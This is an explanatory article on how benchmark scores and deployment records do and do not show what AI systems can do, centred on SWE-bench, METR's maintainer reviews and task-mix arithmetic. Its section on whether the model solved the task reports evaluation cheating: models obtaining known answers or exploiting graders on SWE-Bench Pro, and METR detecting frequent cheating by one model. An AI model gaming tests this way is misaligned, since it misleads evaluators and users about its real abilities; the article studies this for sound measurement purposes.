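# Real-world deployment data and benchmark results as evidence of what AI systems can do

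## What benchmarks and deployment data can show about capability

Developers of AI systems publish two kinds of evidence about what their systems can do. The older kind is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Developers release most new models with a list of these scores. The newer kind is deployment data, records of what happened when people or organisations used a system for their own purposes. A few developers now publish summaries of these records, some covering hundreds of thousands of working sessions. Researchers, buyers and regulators use both kinds to judge claims about AI, and they disagree about how much each can support.

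A typical claim is that a model can fix real software bugs, and the evidence needed to support it depends on what the speaker means by "can". The speaker may mean that the model is able to repair such bugs when it has suitable tools, clear instructions and perhaps several attempts. This is a claim about capability, which is what a system can do when it has a fair chance. The speaker may instead mean that programmers who hand over their bugs will usually get working repairs back, which is a claim about reliability, or how consistently a system succeeds at a kind of task in real use.

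Two models with the same average score can differ in how many tasks they can do and how reliably they do them. Suppose two models each attempt the same ten bugs many times. Model A repairs six of the bugs on every attempt and never repairs the other four. Model B has a 60% chance of repairing any of the ten on each attempt. Both average 60%. With five attempts at each bug, Model B has about a 99% chance of repairing a given bug at least once (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99), so it can repair more of the bugs than Model A, which still repairs only six. But if a user needs all five attempts to succeed, Model B has only about an 8% chance on a given bug (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), so Model A is more reliable on the six bugs it can repair.

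Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran each task several times, took the share of runs that succeeded (p), computed (2p − 1)² and averaged the result over all tasks. The measure equals 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. Over many runs, Model A would score 1 and Model B 0.04. Model A scores 1 even though it never fixes four of the bugs, so the measure should be reported with a success rate. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks such as web research and one that simulates customer service. Agents, AI systems that can take actions with software tools, often failed to repeat a success on a task they could solve. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved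 only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster.

Rabanser and colleagues got these results from benchmarks, so benchmarks can provide some evidence about reliability if testers repeat the tasks and vary the wording and the environment. However, most published scores for agents come from a single run in a fixed environment, and no test environment contains the half-written requests and unfamiliar code of everyday work. Benchmarks are therefore mainly evidence about capability, while deployment data is mainly evidence about reliability. Deployment data can also prove that a system has a capability, but not that it lacks one. A documented repair of a hard bug proves that the system can make that repair, but a lack of such repairs may just mean that users didn't ask for them.

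### What goes into a score and a usage record

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench, a well-known test of bug fixing, combines the four parts that any benchmark needs: tasks, conditions, a grader and a score. Each task comes from a problem that programmers had already reported and solved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Under the test conditions, the model receives the original report and the code as it stood before the repair, but it does not receive the tests that will judge its work. The grader runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that already passed and should still pass, to check that the repair has not broken anything else. A repair counts only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks repaired. SWE-bench Verified consists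 of the 500 tasks left after engineers reviewed 1,699 and discarded those in which they found faults.

Software tests of this kind are automated graders, programs that mark an answer right or wrong. When no program can mark the answer, as with an essay or legal advice, testers use human experts or a model grader, an AI model that labels or scores another model's outputs.

The conditions also include elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to get a model's best performance. A low score under weak elicitation is poor evidence that a model can't do the task. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three of these projects to review AI-written repairs. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a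 reviewer's comments. METR therefore did not present the rejections as showing a limit on capability, and thought that better prompting would fix many of the rejected repairs.

A developer can record more varied data when people use its system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) drew on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people. These counts measure volume. The records also contain user actions, such as instructions and corrections. Outcomes appear as passing tests or as code that the user saved to the project, and failures as error messages, repeated attempts and complaints. The developer also knows what it later repaired, and may publish a postmortem, which describes a failure, its cause and its repair. If the failure caused harm or nearly did, it may count as an incident under a law or in a public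 database, each of which has its own definition.

Much of this record depends on interpretation. Anthropic had a model grader read the transcripts and judge whether each user got what they wanted, and reserved the label "verified success" for sessions that also contained hard evidence, such as a passing test suite. The company could not see whether anyone later used the code. It sees even less when other businesses build products on its models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted tool calls, the single actions in which an agent runs a command or sends a message, because the company had no dependable way to group such customers' requests into sessions.

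That choice of unit matters because a count of events has to be compared with exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, provided roughly 450,000 trips a week in 2025. Three crashes in such a week would be one per 150,000 trips, while three crashes in a trial of 4,500 trips would be one per 1,500. With agents, the choice of unit can skew the results by itself. A coding job with 200 file edits adds 200 tool calls to Anthropic's sample, and a job that ends with one email adds one, so long jobs make up a larger share of the sample than they do of all jobs.

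### From a number to a conclusion

A score on fixing 500 old Python bugs matters because of what people infer from it. Test theory, which psychologists and educators developed for examinations, has names for the two inferences discussed here.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a model passes a bug-fixing test because it has memorized the published repair, the score partly measures memory. This usually happens because of contamination, which means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. One way to examine construct validity is to compare results across many benchmarks. Those that supposedly measure reasoning should agree more with one another than with benchmarks of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Its premise was that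 few benchmarks, if any, had been validated this way, so comparing a new benchmark with an established one may only compare it with another invalid test.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts a later outcome, such as success in real use. A firm could rank several models by their SWE-bench scores, try them all on its own bugs, and see whether the order holds. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes this agreement between rankings as the standard for judging agent leaderboards. The least demanding version holds back some of a benchmark's own tasks and checks whether the ranking carries over to them. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the ranking will hold in real use, but failing it is a serious problem for a leaderboard. The reasoning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains why passing is not enough. Statisticians understand well the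 assumptions needed to predict performance from a score when the new tasks are sampled at random from the same source. A firm's own bugs are not a random sample from the 12 open-source projects SWE-bench draws on, so predicting workplace performance from a SWE-bench score requires further assumptions that need to be checked.

A test can predict performance on other tasks well even if it doesn't measure the skill it is named for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that scores correlate strongly even across nominally different fields. A mathematics test might therefore predict bug fixing fairly well just because stronger models do better at most things. This is why *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, checked both whether differences in score correspond to differences in relevant outside results and whether the scores add any information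 to a general measure of capability. It describes the relation between academic scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped".

### The dispute over benchmarks

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well on an accepted measure but disappointed in use. It sorts the causes into three types. "Proxy displacement" means that a convenient measure stands in for the thing of interest, as when a coding assistant's programs pass their tests although about 40% contain a known type of security weakness. "Temporal collapse" means that testers mistake performance at one moment for a lasting gain. For example, students finish assignments faster with AI help, but nobody checks what they can do without it a month later. "Distributional concealment" means that a good average hides bad results for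 particular groups or places.

Their remedy is to measure utility, which they define as a change in the user. In their notation, U = C_after − C_before, where C is a list of indicators, such as decision quality or skill retention, for one kind of person with one goal in one setting. The baseline can be the person's ability before any contact with the system, which shows lasting change, or their unaided ability at the same moment, which shows immediate help. They give the example of a hypothetical firm deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports an 89% test score and says tickets are completed 32% faster. A study of utility might find a gain of 0.4 for senior engineers, a loss of 0.3 for juniors and a loss of 0.5 in security review, none of which would show in the vendor's figures.

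Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that harder benchmarks would help but would not close the gap, because making a test harder does not make fluent answers correct, and a one-time test cannot detect a skill that decays. They also argue that monitoring after release is not enough, because it finds harm only after the rollout. They concede that studies of utility are expensive, but weigh that expense against the cost of the failures. They conclude that for any system with serious consequences, benchmark performance is "necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility".

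The collection shows that the gap can occur and gives a useful account of how. It cannot show how often, because the authors chose cases in which score and outcome had diverged and did not count the systems that scored well and then worked. (The number of cases varies within the paper, between 24 and 28.) Several of the systems are not generative AI. One is a hospital model for predicting sepsis, which missed 67% of cases, and another scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. At least one entry, on AI-written study notes, relies on general research on memory and includes no measured outcome for any AI system. Calling a good score "necessary" for utility also goes too far, since a useful model can do badly on a faulty test. Utility is also separate from the claim about bugs, since a model may well be able to fix them while the engineers around it lose their skills.

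*Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, a 2025 opinion piece by Chowdhury and Kumar in Transformer, gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that had impressive SWE-bench results but performed unevenly in hands-on trials and got caught in slow, error-prone loops. Chowdhury and Kumar describe the problem as "unreliable performance" rather than poor performance, so their objection is to inferring reliability from a test of capability. They have an interest in the subject because they lead organisations that evaluate AI, including a company that builds tools for evaluation under real conditions. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the world, and cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions.

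Few defenders of benchmarks deny their faults. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts the case against benchmarks before making a scientific case for them. Part of his case concerns model rankings, which stayed the same when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks, even though the models' accuracy changed. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts this finding but argues that rankings hold steady only among models with the same training data. Competing companies do not share their training data, so the finding is less useful for choosing between commercial products.

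The practical defence of benchmarks is stronger. Anyone who has the tasks and the grader can repeat a benchmark. An outside body can test every company's model on equal terms, as the research organisation Epoch AI does by using the same documented settings for each. Results can also be available before any customer uses the product. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* explains why regulators need this most. A product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot, but a regulator cannot experiment on the public in the same way, so it has to rely on evidence that is comparable and open to challenge in advance.

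Deployment data has none of these advantages. The records are private, the developer decides which of them to summarise, and outsiders cannot rerun the sessions. Companies have no common definition of a successful session. The users are also self-selected, and nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering. People may give a system easier work than it could manage, a gap in autonomy that Anthropic calls the deployment overhang. But deployment data does show how systems behave in actual use. The US standards agency NIST calls monitoring after release crucial because AI systems vary and behave in ways that are hard to predict, and no fixed list of tasks can cover that.

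A sound benchmark is therefore better than deployment data for showing that a model can fix real bugs. But a firm that wants to know whether the model will fix bugs in the firm's own code needs outcomes from actual use, preferably at that firm.

### Errors in both directions

Benchmark results and usage records can each overstate or understate what an AI system can do, so no standard adjustment will correct either one.

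| Evidence | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Project maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests, METR found. | A hidden test looks for a function name that the task never mentions, so correct repairs fail, as OpenAI discovered. |
| Deployment data | A session ends with passing tests and counts as a success, and the user deletes the code the next day, out of Anthropic's sight. | Novices reach verified success in 15% of sessions and more expert users in 28–33%, so an influx of beginners can lower the average while the model stays the same. |

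Both errors in the top row come from SWE-bench Verified. Unfair tests lower the scores of models that solve a problem differently from the original programmer, and lenient tests raise the scores of models that write code no maintainer would accept. These effects do not cancel out predictably, so two models with the same score may have been affected by them to different degrees.

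## Checking what a benchmark score measures

A reader can check six things about a benchmark score: whether the benchmark's makers defined the ability, whether the tasks are a fair sample of it, whether the grader marks correctly, whether the model had already seen the answers, whether it solved the tasks or exploited the scoring, and whether scores can still rise much further. SWE-bench Verified has had problems with most of these, and so has SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in its place.

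### Defining the ability and choosing the tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see how well their makers had justified them. From 46,114 papers at six leading research conferences, the reviewers kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. A language model screened out papers that did not fit, and 29 specialists examined the remaining 522 and selected 445. For each benchmark, a specialist recorded what ability its makers wanted to measure, what tasks and scoring they used, and what they claimed from the results.

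Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were of terms with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks of such an ability can rank the same models differently without either containing a mistake. In 61.2% of cases, the ability combined several skills. For example, "agentic capabilities" include working out what the user wants and producing output in the right format, and a single total does not show which of these a model is bad at.

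Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% sampled any tasks at random, and 12.3% relied entirely on material that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on such material with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

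These percentages are approximate. When two specialists coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also measures whether benchmarks follow good practice, and a benchmark may still be useful even if its paper never defines the ability being tested.

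SWE-bench is more realistic than most benchmarks because its tasks are problems that programmers reported. Its sample is narrow, though, because all the tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI used the score to track progress in autonomous software engineering, which is a much broader ability than fixing bugs in those projects.

Even a fair sample of tasks leaves some chance error in the score. For a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. If one model leads another by two points on this test, the difference may be due to chance, unless a task-by-task comparison shows otherwise.

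Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to identify models' underlying abilities from the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Some of that agreement came from model size, because the average correlation fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted from each model's score the score predicted from its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

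Kearns then used factor analysis, a technique from psychology for finding a few hidden variables that could explain many correlated scores. The standard version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzle sets shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted a factor like this as a general ability, but it rose with model size, and Kearns concluded that it was mostly a proxy for size. In Kearns's alternative, each hidden ability depends on the logarithm of the model's size plus a part that size doesn't explain, and the score on each puzzle set depends on the abilities plus an error specific to that set. Scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the success rate of random guessing. This version produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns relates them roughly to simple parsing, reasoning with some feel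 for language, and keeping track of several steps.

The evidence for this statistical model is mixed. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size divided the variation almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve may be the main reason the dominant factor broke up. Kearns also hid one puzzle set at a time and predicted how the top fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the main rival method and 3.56 for size alone, but the improvement over the rival was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The finding about size is more useful to someone reading a list of scores, because a high score on a test of "reasoning" may mostly reflect the model's size.

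### Whether the grader marks correctly

The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from the change that programmers made to resolve the original problem, and a solution must pass all of them. Because the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, a different correct fix may fail.

One of OpenAI's examples comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user had reported a fault in a function that solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p) by finding the numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function did not return it. The programmers fixed this along with two other problems in the same function, and their tests covered all three. The benchmark task describes only the missing zero, so models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

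To find out how common such faults were, OpenAI examined the 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description left out, as in the SymPy case. Another 5.1% had other faults.

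The 59.4% figure applies only to those hard tasks, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the full set, so the problem was more common than outsiders had thought. The 16% is a minimum, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 tended to fail, and tasks with tests so weak that wrong repairs pass are unlikely to be in that group.

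Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for those weak tests. They added tests for parts of the code that the originals did not reach, and generated plausible but wrong repairs to see which ones passed. Their stronger tests rejected about one in five of the repairs that had previously passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. But stricter tests can also reject correct repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because those tests depended on details of the original repair. And no set of tests covers everything that matters to a project, as METR found when maintainers rejected repairs that had passed.

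OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on a second audit. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, classed 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspect task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

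Some tests and task descriptions made correct work fail, while other tests let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose the second kind of fault as the main one in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

An outsider who knows only the score and the share of broken tasks can calculate limits for the pass rate on the sound tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes out of 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are sound. In the worst case, the model passed all 219 broken tasks and 368 of the sound ones, or 72%. In the best case, it passed all 512 sound tasks and 75 of the broken ones. The pass rate on sound tasks is therefore between about 72% and 100%. For a score s and a broken share b, the lower limit is (s − b) / (1 − b), or 0 if that is negative, and the upper limit is s / (1 − b), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

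The same formula gives a range of 0% to 33% for the earlier score of 23.3%. So if the estimate of 30% is right, the pass rate on sound tasks rose by at least 38 points, from 33% or less to 72% or more. Broken tasks cannot explain that rise, but it could still have happened because models had seen the answers or exploited the scoring.

The range also depends on who decides what counts as broken. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed only tasks with published evidence of a specific fault, 113 in total. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised edition of the benchmark, repaired or retired 480 tasks.

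| Count | Tasks set aside | Possible pass rate on the rest, given a score of 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 | 77–95% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 73–100% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 70–100% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 480 | 43–100% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since a task that needed some repair may still have been useful before. A developer can remove most of this uncertainty by publishing which tasks its model passed, so readers can recalculate the score without the broken ones.

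Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, checked how SWE-Bench Pro graded individual answers. It randomly chose 30 tasks, ran 10 model configurations three times on each, and had an AI model judge the repairs. VentureBeat reported that the official tests rejected 24% of the repairs the AI model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. If the 24% rate held for the whole benchmark, a programmer who solved every task correctly would score 76%, below the 80.3% that a model had already reached. Either the estimate is too high for the full benchmark, or something was helping the best model pass tests it could not see.

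### Whether the model has seen the answers

Remembering the original repair could also help a model solve a task. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects that many AI developers also use as training data, so contamination is hard to avoid. OpenAI first noticed signs of it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the task description never mentioned. In its written reasoning, the model named the setting and the later software version that had introduced it.

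OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized material. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details from the tested model. A second model rated how much task-specific information the tested model produced, and a third checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in the strongest cases. All three tested models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

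This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points it gained. It did find evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew about requirements that the description left out. Contamination therefore makes unfair tests worse, since a model that remembers the original repair can pass tests that a model working only from the description fails.

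Researchers can estimate the size of the effect by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores dropped significantly on the new questions, probably because of contamination, although new questions can also be harder by accident.

OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges that the revised edition does not remove the risk of memorization, because the public repairs are still older than the models. According to Epoch AI, the 113 tasks in Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, are original, and their solutions have never been added to the public projects. DeepSWE's graders check what the program does, regardless of how it is implemented, which also addresses the problem of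 overly strict tests.

### Whether the model solved the task

A model can also find a way during the test to pass without doing the intended work. NIST calls this evaluation cheating. Under its 2025 definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how it was built, in a way that makes the result invalid. NIST describes two types. In "solution contamination", the model obtains the answer while working on the task, so the term covers more than contamination of the training data. In "grader gaming", the model exploits a flaw in the scoring.

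NIST explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, so the definition applies even if the model broke no explicit rule or did not understand what the testers wanted. If a model exploits a loophole that nobody had forbidden, its score no longer measures the skill. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

NIST searched its own records and found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity test. Later work on newer models found much larger effects. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran SWE-Bench Pro for the coding-tool company Cursor under conditions that prevented models from accessing the known answers. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer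 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On a related test in several programming languages, the lead of Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6 shrank by more than half, from about 15 points to 6. The stricter conditions may also have removed some legitimate help, so cheating may not account for all of each drop.

The treatment of cheating made an even larger difference when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested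 with the same setup, and it calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | METR gave none |

Counting the attempts as failures can understate capability, because the model might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

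### Whether the scale has room left at the top

METR's estimates differ so widely partly because its test has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) announced an expanded suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a human eight hours or more. A model with a horizon of 11 hours or longer passes most of the shorter tasks, so its estimate depends on its results on those 31. Scoring a few runs differently can then change the estimate substantially. METR considers 270 hours well outside the range the suite can measure reliably.

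When a benchmark scored as a percentage lacks hard tasks, models cluster near the maximum. Several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge, and it no longer distinguishes them much. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. A missing score is not evidence that the model did badly. It doesn't prove that the test was too easy either, because developers also leave out results for reasons of cost or strategy.

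The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. If no honest solution could pass the 82 or so faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest honest score would be about 418 out of 500, or 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. The models were running out of tasks they could fairly pass, but someone might have concluded from these scores that AI progress in coding was slowing.

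The repaired SWE-Bench Pro already does little to distinguish the strongest systems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that they now solve almost every task, and it provides a harder subset to tell them apart. The full set still works for weaker models, so it can help a company choose between small, cheap ones.

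## Estimating performance in use from a benchmark score

Suppose a coding benchmark has fair tasks and a reliable grader, and a model scores 80% on it. A firm that adopts the model may still see a very different success rate. Its reviewers may reject code that passes the tests, or more of its work may consist of tasks the model does badly. The firm may also give the model less information than the benchmark does, or more chances to correct a mistake. A stricter standard of success can only lower the rate, but a different mix of tasks or different working conditions can raise or lower it.

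### A stricter standard of success

In its March 2026 study of AI-written code, METR kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but had maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, judge the results. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good code could fail the tests.

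The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They reviewed each one on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR told them to ignore their usual rule that a change must come with its own tests, which made the standard slightly easier for the models to meet.

Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68%. METR divided every acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because the original human changes all pass the tests. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two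 gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers would reject good AI changes as often as they rejected good human ones. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and about 30 at the high end, so it is clearly real, but its size is approximate.

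For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the change failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was poorly written. How often each reason applied varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

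A firm might not mind poor style if a programmer could fix it in a few minutes. METR therefore tried a looser standard that counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The success rates under this standard were still only about half the test scores, so maintainers' objections to small flaws do not explain the gap.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend went the other way. METR also warned that the gap is not a fixed limit on capability, and newer models may do better or worse.

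The check on the 31 failing changes found that the tests had rejected valid work on one of 27 tasks. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, so the lower rate found here does not contradict OpenAI's finding of serious faults in at least 16% of the benchmark.

How much to cut a coding score depends on how the code will be used. Maintainers of large open-source projects have to work with a change for years, but someone who needs a script to run once may only care whether the output is right. For that person, the test score may be close to the system's actual performance.

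### A different mix of tasks

A benchmark's overall score is a weighted average, and its makers set the weights by choosing how many tasks of each type to include. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models what happens when an organisation's work has a different mix of tasks. "Jagged" means a system's performance is uneven across tasks. Gans finds that a system does worse in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

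The arithmetic is short. For each type of task i, let eᵢ be the system's error rate, bᵢ the share of the benchmark and wᵢ the share of the organisation's use. Each set of shares adds up to 1. Then:

deployment error − benchmark error = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × eᵢ

The table applies this to a system with error rates of 2%, 10% and 40% on three types of task.

| Type of task | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of use | Effect on error, in points |
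|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Moderate | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hard | 40% | 0.1 | 0.5 | +16.0 |
| Overall error | | 8.2% | 23.4% | +15.2 |

The system's error rate on each type of task is the same in both settings, yet its overall error rate nearly triples. Another firm, with 90% routine work and 10% moderate work, would see an overall error rate of only 2.8%. If the system had the same error rate on every type of task, the mix would not affect the overall rate. A buyer who knows the three error rates but not the mix can say only that the overall rate will be between 2% and 40%.

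Gans gives a reason to expect that models will often perform worse in use than on a benchmark. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pillars are tasks the model can do, and longer spans between them sag more. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A benchmark that tests each area of knowledge once is like the first average, and a user's experience is like the second. In general, the second average equals the first multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. If the pillars are placed at random, CV is 1 and the average error users experience is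 twice that measured by the benchmark. Adding more pillars at random shortens the spans but doesn't change that ratio.

This result depends on users' tasks falling evenly along the bridge, so that the largest gaps in the model's knowledge contain the most tasks. Developers may instead train most heavily on common tasks, and then a benchmark full of rare problems would make the system look worse than users find it. The condition in the later paper allows for both cases.

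Users can also change the mix of tasks. If the firm in the table learns to keep its hard tasks away from the system, the system's remaining work is 40% routine and 60% moderate, and the error rate falls to 6.8%. That is better than the benchmark figure, but the system now does only half of the firm's work.

Real differences between task types can be as large as those in the example. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested a model on filling in two heart-disease registries, for which staff normally read patients' records and answer set questions. Accuracy was 96% on the simplest category of question and 62% on the most complex. At those rates, the model would score 79% on a registry with equal numbers of each and about 93% on one with nine simple questions for every complex one. Accuracy also varied within categories, averaging 77% across 22 questions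 that called for clinical interpretation but ranging from 12% to 100% on individual questions. Reweighting a score by category therefore works only if the firm's tasks resemble the benchmark's tasks within each category.

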